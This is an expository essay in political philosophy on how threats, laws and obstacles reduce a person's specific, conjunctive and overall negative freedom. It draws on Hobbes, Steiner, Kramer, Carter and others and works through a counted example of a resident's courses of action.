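# Specific, conjunctive and overall freedom: how constraints reduce an agent's options

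## Being free to do one thing and being free overall

Political philosophers use "freedom" (and "liberty", which most treat as a synonym) in two kinds of judgement. Some judgements concern a single act, such as whether a person is free to leave the country or to speak at a meeting. Others concern a total, such as whether one person is freer than another, or whether citizens lost freedom under a new government. It is not obvious how the total depends on the single acts, because a person can be free to do each of several things but not free to do them together. Threats and many laws leave every single act available, and philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether such constraints take away any freedom at all.

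The usual example is a mugging. The mugger says "Your money or your life!" and is ready to stab anyone who refuses, so the victim hands over his wallet. Nearly everyone would say that the victim lost some freedom, but it is harder to say what he lost the freedom to do. He was free to hand over the wallet, since he did, and he was also free to keep it, because nothing held his arm or moved his hand. Garnett (2022) points out in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* that a victim who refuses gets stabbed but still has his wallet.

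Laws raise the same difficulty. When Ian Carter, who later wrote the first book-length study of the measurement of freedom, was ten, his father took him to the border between East and West Germany, where a wide strip of grass lay in front of a fence and watchtowers. His father told him that if he walked onto the grass a soldier would shout "Halt!", and that if he kept going the soldier would shoot (interview in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter and Costella 2021). Nothing blocked the first steps across the grass. Most criminal law is milder, but it too leaves the forbidden act possible and punishes whoever does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) raises the question of whether such laws leave people's freedom untouched if they obey and so are never punished.

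### One act, two acts and the total

In another of Garnett's examples, nothing prevents a person from going to the park today, and nothing prevents her from going to the beach today. But the park and the beach lie in opposite directions, both far from her house, and she cannot physically get to both in a day. She is free to go to the park and free to go to the beach, but she is not free to go to both.

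*Specific freedom* is the freedom to perform one particular act, considered by itself. *Conjunctive freedom* is the freedom to perform two or more acts together or in sequence. Here she has two specific freedoms but lacks the conjunctive freedom to do both acts. If she can do A and B together, then she can do each of them, but being able to do each doesn't imply that she can do both. A complete list of someone's specific freedoms therefore doesn't determine which conjunctive freedoms that person has.

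*Overall freedom* is how free she is in total, judged over all the courses of action open to her. A course of action is a full combination or sequence of acts and omissions over a stated period. Suppose she has to go by bus, while a friend in the same street has a car fast enough to reach both places in a day. For these outings, the two women have the same two specific freedoms. If overall freedom were a simple count of specific freedoms, the outings would add equally to each woman's overall freedom, even though only the friend can visit both places in a day. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, draws the general conclusion that the units to count are combinations of "conjunctively exercisable" options, meaning sets of freedoms that a person can exercise together, either at once or one after another. Carter describes overall freedom more loosely as some kind of aggregation over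 specific freedoms, which is right so long as the aggregation includes how those freedoms combine.

In the park-and-beach case, unlike the mugging, distance rather than another person keeps her from visiting both places. Kramer would say that she is merely unable to visit both, as he is unable to run a mile in under three minutes. He calls someone *unfree* to do something only if they could have done it had other people's actions, or their readiness to act, not prevented it. If she owned a car like her friend's, in which she could make both trips, and a neighbour took it, she would again depend on a bus that could get her to either place but not both. She would then be unfree to visit both, but still free to visit either one.

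Not everyone thinks overall freedom is worth calculating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls held that claims about "more" or "equal" liberty are shorthand for whether people have an adequate list of specific liberties, chosen for the sake of other values. Carter replies, in the interview with Costella, that anyone who values freedom as such, and not only the particular things it lets people do, must care how much of it there is. The dispute bears on the mugging, because a list of single acts would still include both "hand over the wallet" and "keep the wallet" after the threat. A defender of lists could add a combination of acts, but would then no longer be considering acts one at a time.

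### Negative freedom and its three terms

All of this concerns *negative freedom*, the absence of obstacles, usually ones due to other people. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) treats it roughly as a matter of which doors are open to a person, and *positive* freedom as a matter of whether she is master of her own life. A driver who meets no roadblocks has negative freedom, but she may lack positive freedom if her craving for cigarettes takes her to the tobacconist when she wants to be catching a train. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, objected that talk of two kinds hides a common form. Every claim about an agent's freedom has the form "*x* is (or is not) free from *y* to do or become *z*", where *x* is the agent, *y* a constraint or barrier, and *z* an action or condition. "Freedom from" and "freedom to" only emphasize different parts of this relation. Where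 a part seems to be missing, the context supplies it. People who campaign for freedom from hunger want everyone to be free from certain economic and political barriers to getting enough food. "Smith is free to leave the country" may mean only that no law stops him, whether or not he has the fare.

In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Skinner describes the belief in a single formula of this sort as one of the most widely accepted claims in the theory of liberty. Berlin resisted it, and according to the Open University, he replied that some important cases of freedom do not fit the three-part form. The mugging fits it well enough, and the formula helps to locate the difficulty. The victim is clearly *x*. Someone who wants to say that the mugger took away freedom can broaden *y* to include costs and fears as well as walls and locked doors. Or she can reconsider *z* and ask whether what the victim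 is no longer free to do is a single act.

Stretching *y* is the more natural move, and many philosophers make it. But a penalty is a burden only to somebody who minds it, so if burdens count as barriers, a person's freedom depends in part on what she wants. Negative theorists have reason to keep freedom independent of desires. If being free meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become perfectly free by ceasing to want anything her owner forbids. Writers who find that result unacceptable say that freedom is the absence of obstacles to whatever a person *might* want to do. The strictest of them hold the *pure negative view*, on which only physical impossibility, and never burdens or fear, makes someone unfree to act. The mugging is hardest for them to account for, since they cannot appeal to how much the victim dreads the knife.

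### Free persons and free acts

Garnett distinguishes between free persons and free acts. The mugger's victim is free to hand over his wallet, because nothing prevents him from doing it, but he does not do so *freely*, because he acts under coercion. In Garnett's terms, it is an unfree act that the victim was free to perform. This distinction might suggest that the mugger made only the act unfree and left the victim exactly as free as before.

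This difference corresponds to one between coercion and prevention. Nobody can coerce a person into an act he never performs, whereas a successfully prevented act does not take place. If a police officer shouts "freeze or I'll shoot!" and the suspect freezes, the freezing counts as something he does. Coercion is therefore primarily a fact about acts, and prevention a fact about persons. Specific, conjunctive and overall freedom all belong to persons. Whether the victim has the specific freedom to keep his wallet is a question about him and his opportunities, and the answer does not depend on what he goes on to do.

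On a negative theory, how free a person is can differ considerably from how free her acts are. Garnett imagines someone with so many options that she is paralysed by indecision and does nothing. She performs no acts, and therefore no free ones, but negative theorists would still call her very free. Positive theorists typically would not. For the Stoics or Spinoza, a free person just is one who succeeds in acting freely, in their demanding senses of the word.

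Garnett uses a larger-scale case to argue that the mugging does not concern the act alone. An enslaved person who acts under coercion for most of her life acts unfreely for most of her life, and a theory of negative freedom that could still describe her as substantially free would be mistaken. This argument relies on a firm intuition about an extreme case, and it will not persuade someone prepared to give the intuition up. But it requires little of a negative theorist, who can accept that widespread coercion lowers a person's freedom without agreeing that she has to act in some special way, or act at all, to be free.

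### Hobbes on fear and liberty

Thomas Hobbes was prepared to give up the intuition, at least for liberty in what he took to be its proper sense. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined liberty as the absence of "external impediments of motion". Water lacks the liberty to spread while banks hold it in. A man kept in bed by sickness lacks the power to move, not the liberty, because the impediment lies in him. Fear also lies in the person who feels it, and Hobbes concluded that "fear and liberty are consistent". One of his examples is a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink, but who could have refused to. Another is a man who pays a debt only for fear of prison, though nobody hindered him from keeping the money. Hobbes held more generally that when people do something for fear of the law, they were at liberty not to do it.

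Hobbes based this on his theory of choice. Pettit (2005) explains in *Liberty and Leviathan* that Hobbes took deliberation to be an alternation of appetites and fears that ends when one of them leads to action. Fear enters the process in the same way as greed, so an act done from fear is as voluntary as one done from greed. Hobbes also argued on practical grounds that if fear of death made agreements void, enemies could never make a binding peace and laws would have no force, since people consent to both out of that fear.

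Hobbes thought that law does reduce people's liberty in some sense. He called civil laws "artificial chains" and said that they hold because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult. For him, the liberty of a subject, as opposed to bodily liberty, lies in whatever the sovereign has left unregulated, such as buying and selling or choosing where to live. Kramer draws a related contrast between physical freedom, which is being able to do something, and *deontic* freedom, which is being permitted to do it. For example, Kramer is able to assault the person ahead of him in a queue but is not permitted to, and he is permitted to run a mile in under four minutes but is not able to. A criminal statute removes a permission, but that cannot be all the threatened citizen loses. A mugger has no authority to forbid anything, yet his victim seems to lose something very similar.

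Hobbes's examples show that each man could have omitted the act, so fear does not remove specific freedoms. They do not settle whether either man is as free overall as he was before the threat. Hillel Steiner, a present-day defender of the pure negative view, sides with Hobbes. He holds that the threat itself removes no options and that unfreedom begins only when someone carries out the sanction. J. P. Day, Carter and Kramer answer that the threat removes the combined option of keeping the wallet and not being stabbed. The two men in *Leviathan* also face different threats, the first from a storm and the second from other people. This difference mattered little to Hobbes, but it matters a good deal to most negative theorists, for whom only the second man, the debtor, could complain of unfreedom.

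On Pettit's reading, Hobbes thought that an obstacle takes away liberty only if it blocks something the agent has already decided to do. Hobbes's modern successors reject this condition. They say that a locked door makes the person inside unfree to leave whether or not she wants to, since otherwise a contented slave could count as free.

To judge whether a threat or rule makes someone less free, one has to begin with her *option set*, which is all the courses of action open to her over a stated period, described fully enough to show combinations of acts as well as single ones. One then identifies the courses that the constraint closes. A constraint is anything that closes a course of action or makes it less likely to succeed if she attempts it. Penalties do not always follow, so the likelihoods need separate treatment. So does *domination*, which is being subject to someone's unchecked power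 to interfere, whether or not he uses it. One can then compare how much is open to her with and without the constraint. Finally, one has to check whether the comparison has missed anything, because some ways of controlling a person may close no course of action.

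## Listing the courses of action open to an agent

An option set has to list whole courses of action because an agent who can do each of two things may be unable to do both, as the trips to the park and the beach showed. This is true of every agent who has a choice about anything. If she has a choice about A, she can do A and she can omit A, but she cannot do both on the same occasion.

Possibility in general works the same way, since a coin can land heads and can land tails but cannot land both on one toss. Ability is a narrower notion, which affects what belongs on the list. Anthony Kenny pointed out in the 1970s that someone facing a shuffled, face-down pack of cards is able to draw a card that is red or black, but is not able to draw a red card at will, or a black one. Later logicians, among them Mark Brown, took "she can do A" to mean that some action available to her would ensure A.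 On this reading, she can draw a card that is red or black because drawing any card ensures that result, but she cannot draw a red card or a black one because no available action ensures either colour. She may also be able to do A and able to do B without being able to do both, because one action may ensure A and another B when no action ensures both.

Schmidt's slightly weaker condition in *Freedom and its Distribution* (2013) is that the agent would have a high enough probability of doing A if she attempted it. He adds that she must be able to make the attempt, which she could not do if, for example, a device in her brain stopped her from forming the intention. On either account, a course belongs on the list only if she could bring about that particular course by trying, so the mere chance that it might happen is not enough.

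### The resident's eight courses

Consider a resident who might publish a pamphlet in the morning (P), work in the afternoon (W) and visit her family in the evening (V). She can do or omit each of these, so the day has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 courses: PWV, PW, PV, WV, P only, W only, V only and "none". The letters show which acts she performs, so on PW she publishes and works but does not visit. The courses are mutually exclusive because she will have completed exactly one of them by bedtime. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, similarly defines an agent's opportunity set as all the mutually exclusive options that the relevant constraints do not rule out. Doing none of the three things also counts as a course, and it is the only one open to a prisoner in chains.

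The act of publishing differs from the course "P only" because it occurs in four courses (PWV, PW, PV and P only). The resident has the specific freedom to publish if at least one of these is open, and the conjunctive freedom to publish and visit if PWV or PV is open. All her specific and conjunctive freedoms can therefore be worked out from the list of courses, but the list of courses can't be worked out from the single acts open to her. Suppose six of her eight courses were closed, leaving only PWV and "none". She could still publish, work and visit, and she could still omit any of them, so a list of single acts and omissions would have the same six entries as before.

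*The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) describes Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to a series of railway lines, which helps show where such losses occur. At each set of points, her choice may take her onto a main line with many further branches or into a siding where the options run out. The resident comes to one set of points in the morning, another in the afternoon and a third in the evening. At breakfast she can reach eight destinations. Four remain after her morning choice and two after her afternoon choice. This does not make her less free, since she could choose any of the eight when the day began.

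Now suppose that her employer shuts the factory gate at noon and the printing keeps her in town until one. If she publishes, she can no longer go to work. PWV and PW are therefore already closed at breakfast, and the day has six courses instead of eight. They are closed even if she doesn't publish and so never finds the gate shut. Carter and Shnayderman make this point about other people's conduct in general. Most of what others would do to open or close the lines ahead never happens, because the agent doesn't go that way, but all of it affects how free she is now. Whoever draws up the list has to follow every branch to its end and ask what other people would do there.

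### How long, in what order and how finely

The number eight depends on choices about what to list, such as the period covered. Over two such days there are 8 × 8 = 64 courses, provided that nothing she does on the first day affects the second. The period should last at least as long as the effects of the constraint under discussion, because a list that stops at midnight would leave out the fact that a pamphlet published today would keep her out of work tomorrow. The number also depends on whether different orders count as different courses. In the example, the parts of the day fix the order. If she could do the three things at any hour, and if it mattered which came first (she might want to warn her family before the pamphlet appears), there would be sixteen courses: one with no acts, three with one, six with two and six with all three.

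It is harder to decide how finely to describe the acts, because the choice affects what proportion of the courses a constraint removes. Suppose the resident's afternoon work is split into two shifts, either of which she can take without the other. Her day again has sixteen courses, rather than the eight on the original list. If someone then locks the workplace until the next morning, she loses courses on either description and the same four remain, but they are half of the original list and a quarter of the longer one.

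Philosophers who want to measure freedom have met this problem in two forms. The *problem of indefinite description* is that a single piece of behaviour has any number of true descriptions. A driver who signals a turn by hand has also moved her arm and extended it through the window. Alvin Goldman distinguished acts by the properties they instantiate, so on his view she has performed three acts, and there is no obvious place to stop adding more. Donald Davidson held that these are three descriptions of one bodily movement. Carter, as Cote explains, sides with Davidson because otherwise a count of available acts would have no definite value. On this view, handing out the pamphlet, criticising the mayor and embarrassing her brother are one entry on the resident's list if she would do all three by the same movements.

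Carter also has to account for the effects of movements, since two people may be able to make the same movement with very different results. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping her hands and another cannot, the first seems to have more freedom in that respect. Carter therefore gives each available movement a weight that depends on the size of the region of space and time that its foreseeable effects would occupy. If two movements would have the same effects, he counts those effects once, so a man who could fire a gun with either hand and send the bullet along the same path to the same victim does not have twice the freedom to shoot that victim.

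The *problem of indefinite subdivision* arises because space and time can be divided without limit. Any number of possible movements can be distinguished within the walk to the printer's, so everyone seems to have infinitely many options. To solve this, Carter lays an imaginary grid over space and time, with cells of a fixed size, and counts the ways in which a person's body and the things she uses could occupy them. The cells should be smaller than any movement of interest. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, gives the example of the freedom to visit a museum. If the museum is open only on weekdays, the units can be days. If it also closes for lunch or shuts some of its rooms, and those closures matter to the question, the units have to be hours and rooms.

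In a 2007 article, Garnett objected that Carter treats finer grids as better approximations although there is no definite quantity for them to approximate. Garnett would base the units on what the agent is able to do. For example, nobody can be in Hyde Park at exactly 9:07.32.004 and at no other moment. The shortest possible visit, leaping in through the gate and out again, might last three seconds, so the item to count is a plan that covers all three seconds. Huseynli replies that a sprinter might need only two, so the unit would change from one person to the next, which makes it awkward to compare people's freedom.

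Huseynli also defends the grid with two cases devised by Richard Arneson. One man is in a straitjacket and can move only his thumb, while another is unrestrained and can move everything except his broken thumb. On any grid fine enough to register a thumb, the second man is freer. Making them equally free would require something like a single cell the size of the galaxy, which nobody could have an honest reason to choose. This is convincing for extreme comparisons, but the resident's two shifts show that less extreme ones can depend on the units. It is sensible to settle the description before asking what the constraint does, and to use the same description with and without the constraint. An answer that changes under another reasonable description should not carry much weight.

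Carter hoped that extent in space and time would also explain the value of variety. Twenty-one brands of detergent seem to give a shopper little more freedom than seven do. According to Carter, this is because washing clothes with one brand occupies almost the same region as washing them with another. Likewise, a red car adds less than a train to the options of someone who already has a blue car. Cote gives counterexamples in which the similarity of two acts doesn't match how much they overlap in space. In many Italian cities, he reports, the only reasonably priced restaurants serve pizza or pasta. Eating at one pizzeria is very similar to eating at another across town, but the two acts hardly overlap in space because the buildings, tables and cutlery are all different. A Thai restaurant and a Korean one next door to each other offer more variety although they are closer together. Cote can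 also watch a film, grade essays, play chess or read about the history of hubcaps without turning away from his computer screen, so these very different activities occupy nearly the same place.

It is hard to see how Carter could answer the pizzeria example. Cote's computer example is less clearly a problem for him, because he counts foreseeable effects as well as movements. If the resident wrote her pamphlet, did her job and called her family from a single desk, her movements would barely differ between these courses of action, but the pamphlet would reach readers all over town. The example works better for activities whose effects stay at the desk, such as watching a film or playing chess against the machine. Someone who can do either surely has a real choice, however little the two differ in extent.

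Cote prefers the practice of welfare economists, who leave open what counts as an option and specify it to suit the question at hand. For some purposes, it matters only whether a citizen can criticise the government, not how many different sentences she can utter. He concedes that options specified this way may be value-laden, but points out that they need not be. The resident's list is selective in the same way. It includes publishing, working and visiting because she might complain of losing them, and omits the many slightly different ways of walking to the printer's.

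### A door that will not open

Suppose snow drifts against the resident's only door overnight and she cannot push it open. Each of her three activities requires going out, so "none" is the only course she could complete. Philosophers disagree about whether the other seven courses are closed to her in a sense that reduces her freedom.

On Steiner's two-valued view, a person is either free or unfree to do any given act, and only other people's actions can make her unfree. Nobody put the snow there, so the resident is free to leave the house even though she can't. Huseynli, who defends the two-valued view, argues that people sometimes use "free" this way in ordinary speech, odd as it sounds. When an athlete says that she cannot run faster than Usain Bolt, her coach answers, with some sarcasm, that she is free to, since nobody is preventing her. Kramer's view has three values. He equates freedom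 with ability but calls a person unfree only when other people prevent her from acting. The resident is therefore neither free nor unfree to leave, but merely unable, like the woman who could not reach both the park and the beach. Other writers, including Amartya Sen and G. A. Cohen, equate freedom with ability and unfreedom with inability of any kind, so on their view the snow makes her unfree.

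The three views also differ over some variations on the case. The table shows whether she is free to leave under each view.

| What keeps her in | Steiner | Kramer | Freedom as ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow that nobody put there | Free | Neither | Unfree |
| Snow that a neighbour shovelled against the door | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Natural snow that a neighbour could clear but leaves | Free | Neither | Unfree |
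| Natural snow, and a neighbour who would lock her in if it melted | Unfree | Neither | Unfree |

Huseynli's example of Matteo, who has moved to a remote Pacific island and destroyed his boat, illustrates the last row. Matteo can't swim to Peru, but nobody is keeping him out, so he is free to enter it on the two-valued view. If the Peruvian government then builds a border wall and declares that it will admit nobody, he becomes unfree to enter on that view, although he still couldn't have got there without the wall. Kramer thinks the wall makes no difference to Matteo's freedom, because a person can be unfree to do only what he would be able to do if others did not prevent it. Huseynli thinks Steiner and Carter would say Matteo is unfree, though they have not discussed the point explicitly.

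When the snow is natural and nobody is waiting to lock the resident in, Steiner would count all eight of her courses as open. Kramer would count one as open and the other seven as neither open nor closed by anyone. If freedom is simply ability, one course is open and seven are closed.

Schmidt argues that Steiner's result counts people as free to do too much. He imagines twins, Harry and Henry, who are alike in most respects except that Harry is blind. Henry seems to have more freedom because he can do more, but nobody prevents Harry from doing the things that only Henry can do. Schmidt adds, following Kramer, that if being free to do something required only that nobody prevent it, everyone would be free to jump from the Moon to Jupiter and would have infinitely many similar freedoms. That objection is weaker against a short list fixed in advance, which doesn't include jumping to Jupiter,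 but the twins are a problem for a list of any length. Schmidt also appeals to why people value freedom. A person whose tastes may change, or who wants to try different ways of living, needs options she could really take up.

Huseynli's main objection is that, on Kramer's account, a person can alter her own freedom by damaging herself. A prisoner who could climb the wall if the guards let him is unfree to climb it. If he injures himself so badly that he could not climb it in any case, he is merely unable to, and by Kramer's measure of overall freedom he may be freer than before. Huseynli compares him with the subjects of an authoritarian government who, if freedom depended on desires, could make themselves freer by wanting less. The comparison is only partly fair, because someone who trains to lift heavier weights gains something he can do, which merely wanting less does not provide. The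 strange result about the prisoner depends on how Kramer's formula uses unfreedoms as well as on his distinction between unfreedom and inability.

Those who treat every inability as unfreedom avoid both difficulties, but they treat the snow and the malicious neighbour alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a reason to distinguish them, which is that respecting people includes not constraining them. A person may therefore object to a restriction on something she was already unable to do. For example, a resident who cannot walk might reasonably resent a guard posted to keep her off a hill.

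Someone listing an agent's courses of action need not resolve this dispute first. She can note beside each course whether the agent could complete it by trying and, if not, whether other people or something else would stop the agent. She can also note what other people would do if the natural obstacles were gone, which matters to Steiner and Huseynli but not to Kramer. Readers who hold any of the three views can then find their answer on the same list. Merely crossing out the courses that the agent cannot complete would remove the information that most negative theorists care about.

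### When an obstacle is another person's doing

To make such notes, she has to decide when an obstacle is another person's doing. Friedrich Hayek and some other libertarians count only obstacles that someone imposes intentionally. Schmidt replies with the example of a man who shoots down an aeroplane because he enjoys seeing it light up. The man foresees that the passengers will be seriously injured, but he does not intend this and would prefer them unharmed. If only intentional obstacles count, and if foreseeing an effect is different from intending it, he has not made the disabled survivors unfree to do anything.

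Oppenheim, Steiner and Kramer require only that another person's action cause the obstacle. This covers the aeroplane, but also much else. In another of Schmidt's examples, a wet leaf falls from a tree, glances off a street lamp and lands under a man's foot. He slips on it, breaks his ankle and can't play tennis. On the causal view, the people who put up the lamp have made him unfree to play, though their contribution seems much too slight for that.

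David Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson use moral responsibility as the test instead. Miller's example is a room whose door opens only from the outside. The wind blows it shut while someone is in the room, and the janitor who should have checked it has gone off on a private errand. Miller can say that the person inside is unfree because the janitor is responsible for leaving him there. A causal theorist who counts only actions has to attribute the confinement to the wind. But Miller's view makes the list of options depend on moral theory. An egalitarian and a libertarian could agree on every fact about a poor man who cannot afford basic necessities. They could still list different options for him, because the egalitarian may say that others have made him unfree by failing in a duty to help him, while the libertarian will deny that there was any such duty.

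Huseynli tries to reconcile the two approaches by interpreting moral responsibility as *answerability*. On this view, people are answerable for all their actions, because their actions reflect their evaluative judgments. If workers block a road, a driver can ask them to account for it, whether or not they deserve blame. According to a 2026 development of the idea, reported in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Huseynli co-wrote, agents can in principle be asked to answer for any obstacle their actions cause, so the actions that make others unfree are arguably the same on both views. The people who installed the street lamp would then have made the man unfree to play tennis, but calling him unfree would not accuse them of anything. This makes the causal view less awkward, but it helps Miller less, because he wanted responsibility to exclude some obstacles and to include others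 that nobody's action had caused.

The neighbour who leaves the snow where it is illustrates this second disagreement. Kramer and Huseynli refuse to count omissions as sources of unfreedom because, they argue, hardly any mere inabilities would then be left. People would be unfree to visit Mars, rather than merely unable to, since governments could have spent enough on space travel to make it possible. Schmidt answers with the example of a boy trapped in a cave beside a busy street after a rock rolls across the entrance. The passers-by can see and hear him, and they know that any of them could release him by stepping on a button in the pavement, but none of them does so for weeks. The boy seems unfree to leave, not merely unable to.

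Schmidt's own proposal is meant to include the boy and exclude the trip to Mars. Roughly, a person makes someone else unfree if she imposes or fails to remove an obstacle and the foreseeable result is a worse distribution of freedom than she could have brought about. Schmidt avoids circularity by defining freedom as ability, so that he can describe the distribution without first knowing who is unfree. A neighbour who sees the resident at her window and could clear the snow in a minute, but doesn't, has made her unfree, while a passing snowplough driver with no reason to think that anyone is trapped has not. Nor is anyone unfree to live in a castle made of gold, because building it would take too much from everybody else. The proposal handles these examples well, but it requires some view of what makes one distribution of freedom better than another. Schmidt thinks that people with different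 theories of justice already agree on enough for this purpose. They probably do in the case of the neighbour, but they are less likely to agree about the poor man.

Sometimes no single person is responsible for closing off a course of action. Schmidt borrows an example from Matthew Braham in which an agent can act only if at least two of three other people stay out of her way. Suppose all three obstruct her. Together they prevent her from acting, but she would still be stuck if any one of them stepped aside. Checking each person separately would identify nobody as responsible, so anyone listing her options must also consider groups.

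An obstacle can make an agent unfree whether it is inside or outside her body. If someone breaks a woman's legs, the obstacle is in her body, but another person caused it, and even the strictest causal theorists say that she is unfree to walk. Lack of money can also look like a fact about the person who lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Cohen and others, gives the example of someone who tries to leave a shop with a jacket she can't pay for. The shopkeeper or the police are likely to stop her. Similarly, if the resident can't afford the bus to work, the reason she can't take it may be that the driver would turn her away.

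### Impossible or only difficult

An obstacle may also make a course harder without making it impossible. Oppenheim held that a person can be more or less unfree to do a particular thing. For him, an unscalable wall restricts a person's movement more than a tall wall that an exceptionally fit person could climb. Carter and Steiner, who hold the pure negative view, say that a person is either free or unfree to do a particular thing.

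Huseynli defends the stricter position with the case of Adam, who is climbing a mountain while Victor hangs on to his legs and pulls. Adam still reaches the top, so it would be strange to say that he was unfree to climb the mountain. But Victor made him unable to climb it without resistance. Interference that fails to prevent an act can therefore still remove a course of action that includes it.

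Suppose, likewise, that a neighbour piles furniture across the resident's path, so that she needs an extra hour to get to the printer's. She can still publish. If the delay makes her reach the factory after the gate has shut, she loses PWV and PW. If she would otherwise have spent the hour in a café, all eight courses remain open to her, and the loss appears only on a longer list that includes the café. Much of what people call difficulty is the loss of such combinations, because time and effort spent on one thing are not available for another. A theorist who lists courses in enough detail can record this loss without saying that difficulty makes anyone unfree to perform the difficult act.

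A drawback of the method is that a sufficiently detailed list will also include trivial hindrances. A man who whistles outside the printer's prevents the resident from publishing her pamphlet in silence. On the strict view, he has made her unfree to do something, though hardly anyone would think it worth listing.

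## What a threatened penalty takes away

Suppose the government announces that the police will arrest anyone who publishes a pamphlet and jail them until midnight. Nobody guards the printer's, and a resident would have time to hand out every copy of her pamphlet before the police reached her. Steiner (1975) argued in *Individual Liberty* that neither threats nor offers reduce anyone's liberty. On his view, the announcement leaves her as free as before, and so would the offer of a medal for not publishing.

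Steiner treated threats and offers together because he thought they influence people in the same way. Each makes one action more attractive than another, and the larger the difference, the stronger the influence. It doesn't matter whether the difference comes from a benefit or a harm, so a large reward may sway someone more than a mild threat. Hardly anyone thinks that a promised medal makes the resident unfree to publish. If a threat affects her deliberation in the same way, that effect can't be what makes her unfree.

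Steiner refused to count unpleasant consequences as constraints because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that doing so would make freedom depend on desires. If the unpleasantness of jail removed some of the resident's options, she could regain them by learning to like jail.

### Publishing and then doing something else

J. P. Day in 1977, Carter in 1999 and Kramer in 2003 answered this argument without treating costs as constraints. They would agree with Steiner that the resident can publish. But if she does, the police will lock her up at noon, so she cannot publish and then go to work, or publish and then visit her family. She could have done either if the police had not been ready to jail her, so other people have taken these conjunctive freedoms from her. Her overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to her, and she now has fewer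 of them.

This argument does not depend on how the resident feels about jail. She would lose the same combinations whether she dreaded arrest or hoped for it because it would make her famous.

The argument is usually summarized as saying that the mugger's victim can no longer keep his wallet and not get stabbed. Garnett gives a more exact version, since not getting stabbed is hardly something the victim does. In this version, the victim can no longer keep his wallet and then do anything that a stab wound would prevent, such as walking home. Kramer similarly makes the general point that a person who faces punishment cannot combine disobedience with anything the punishment would stop her from doing.

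Jail closes PWV, PW and PV to the resident. "P only" stays open, because she can publish in the morning and then sit in a cell, neither working nor visiting. The four courses without publishing also stay open, so she has five courses left.

A fine may close fewer courses. Suppose she has to pay it at once with the bus fare she set aside for the evening visit. She walks to work and gets her wages on Fridays, so an afternoon's work would not replace the fare in time. She can still publish and work, but she can't publish and visit. Someone rich enough to pay both the fine and the fare could complete all eight courses.

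| Constraint | Courses closed | Number left open |
|---|---|---|
| Jail for the rest of the day after publishing | PWV, PW, PV | 5 |
| A fine that uses up the fare | PWV, PV | 6 |
| The same fine for someone who can pay both | None | 8 |
| Physical prevention of publishing | PWV, PW, PV, P only | 4 |

These figures assume that the penalty is certain. On this list, the threat of jail is almost as restrictive as a locked printing shop, although she can still do each of the three things: publish, work and visit. The rich resident loses nothing because the list omits the other things she could have bought with the money. On a longer list she would also lose some courses of action, but she would still have far more left than her poorer neighbour.

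Threats that demand an act work the same way as threats that forbid one. If the police jailed people who had *not* published by noon, they would close WV, "W only" and "V only", and again leave five courses. Kramer holds that a person can always refrain from a particular act, if only by surrendering passively to whatever happens to her, unless someone else or a severe mental illness has completely taken over her mind. If he is right, no threatened penalty, however terrible, can remove the specific freedom to disobey a demand.

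An act forbidden under threat may still be possible, depending on how quickly someone enforces the threat. If the police would seize the resident before she handed out a single copy, she could not publish and would have four courses of action instead of five. Carter's father described a soldier at the German border. Carter could have walked onto the grass and faced the consequences, but he could not have crossed the border, because the soldier would have shot him first.

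Prevention can also remove more options than the threat of punishment does. Kramer points out that people often cannot stop an act at the last moment, since that would take constant watching and a very quick response, so they have to block some of the steps that lead to it. To stop the pamphlet, the police might have to padlock the printer's, which would also stop the resident from printing wedding invitations. A law can prohibit publishing while permitting everything a person does on the way to it. A list that included other uses of the printer's would therefore show a larger difference between the padlock and the threat than the table does with its one course.

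Longer jail sentences close more courses, but a list of courses shows this only if it covers the whole sentence. Over two days, the resident has 64 courses if there is no penalty. If publishing on either day leads to jail until that midnight, she has 5 × 5 = 25. If publishing on the first day instead leads to jail until the end of the second, she has 21. She can spend the first day in any of the four ways that don't involve publishing and then choose among five courses on the second, which gives 20, or she can publish on the first day and do nothing else. Preventing her from publishing on both days would leave 4 × 4 = 16. A one-day list would contain five courses under either the short sentence or the long one.

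### From one lost option to less freedom overall

Day thought that one person makes another unfree to do something by making her "retrievably unable" to do it, meaning that she could regain the ability. Panichas (1979), in *Being Unfree to and Being Unfree*, accepted this as an account of being unfree *to* do a particular thing but denied that it shows anyone to be less free. In his example, Mr. Adams has chronic congestion and can either clear his lungs with a violent cough or hold the cough back and go on suffering. Dr. Brown then treats him so successfully that he can do neither. The congestion will probably return, so Adams's inability is retrievable, and by Day's definition Brown has made him unfree to cough. Panichas accepted that conclusion but thought it absurd to say that Adams had less liberty as a result.

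Panichas suspected that only Adams's desires, or the reasonableness of the treatment, could explain why. Another possible explanation is that a man who breathes easily can do many things that a congested man can't, such as climbing several flights of stairs without stopping, so Brown closed a few courses of action but opened many more. But if the treatment had stopped the cough and changed nothing else that Adams could do, a strict count of his options would imply that it had made him very slightly less free. Panichas would presumably take that as a reason to reject the count.

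The jail threat closes three of the resident's courses of action and opens none to compensate, so she has fewer however one weighs them.

### When the loss begins

Steiner could accept that the resident would lose her afternoon and evening by publishing. Having published, she would have four courses open to her at noon if there were no penalty (PWV, PW, PV and "P only"), but only one in a cell. Day, Carter and Kramer identify the same three losses. They date the losses from breakfast, whereas Steiner dates them from the moment the police impose the penalty, so he never counts them if she keeps quiet.

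It isn't clear that Steiner can consistently wait so long. If Huseynli reads him correctly, Steiner would say that a snowed-in resident is unfree to leave when a neighbour would lock her in if the snow melted. At breakfast the police, like the neighbour, have not yet done anything to her, but they would stop her from going to work if she had published. It is hard to see why only the neighbour's readiness should count.

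Kramer's definition of unfreedom covers such cases because it counts other people's readiness to act as a constraint. An obedient citizen is therefore unfree to break the law and then spend the afternoon as she likes, even if she never thinks of breaking it.

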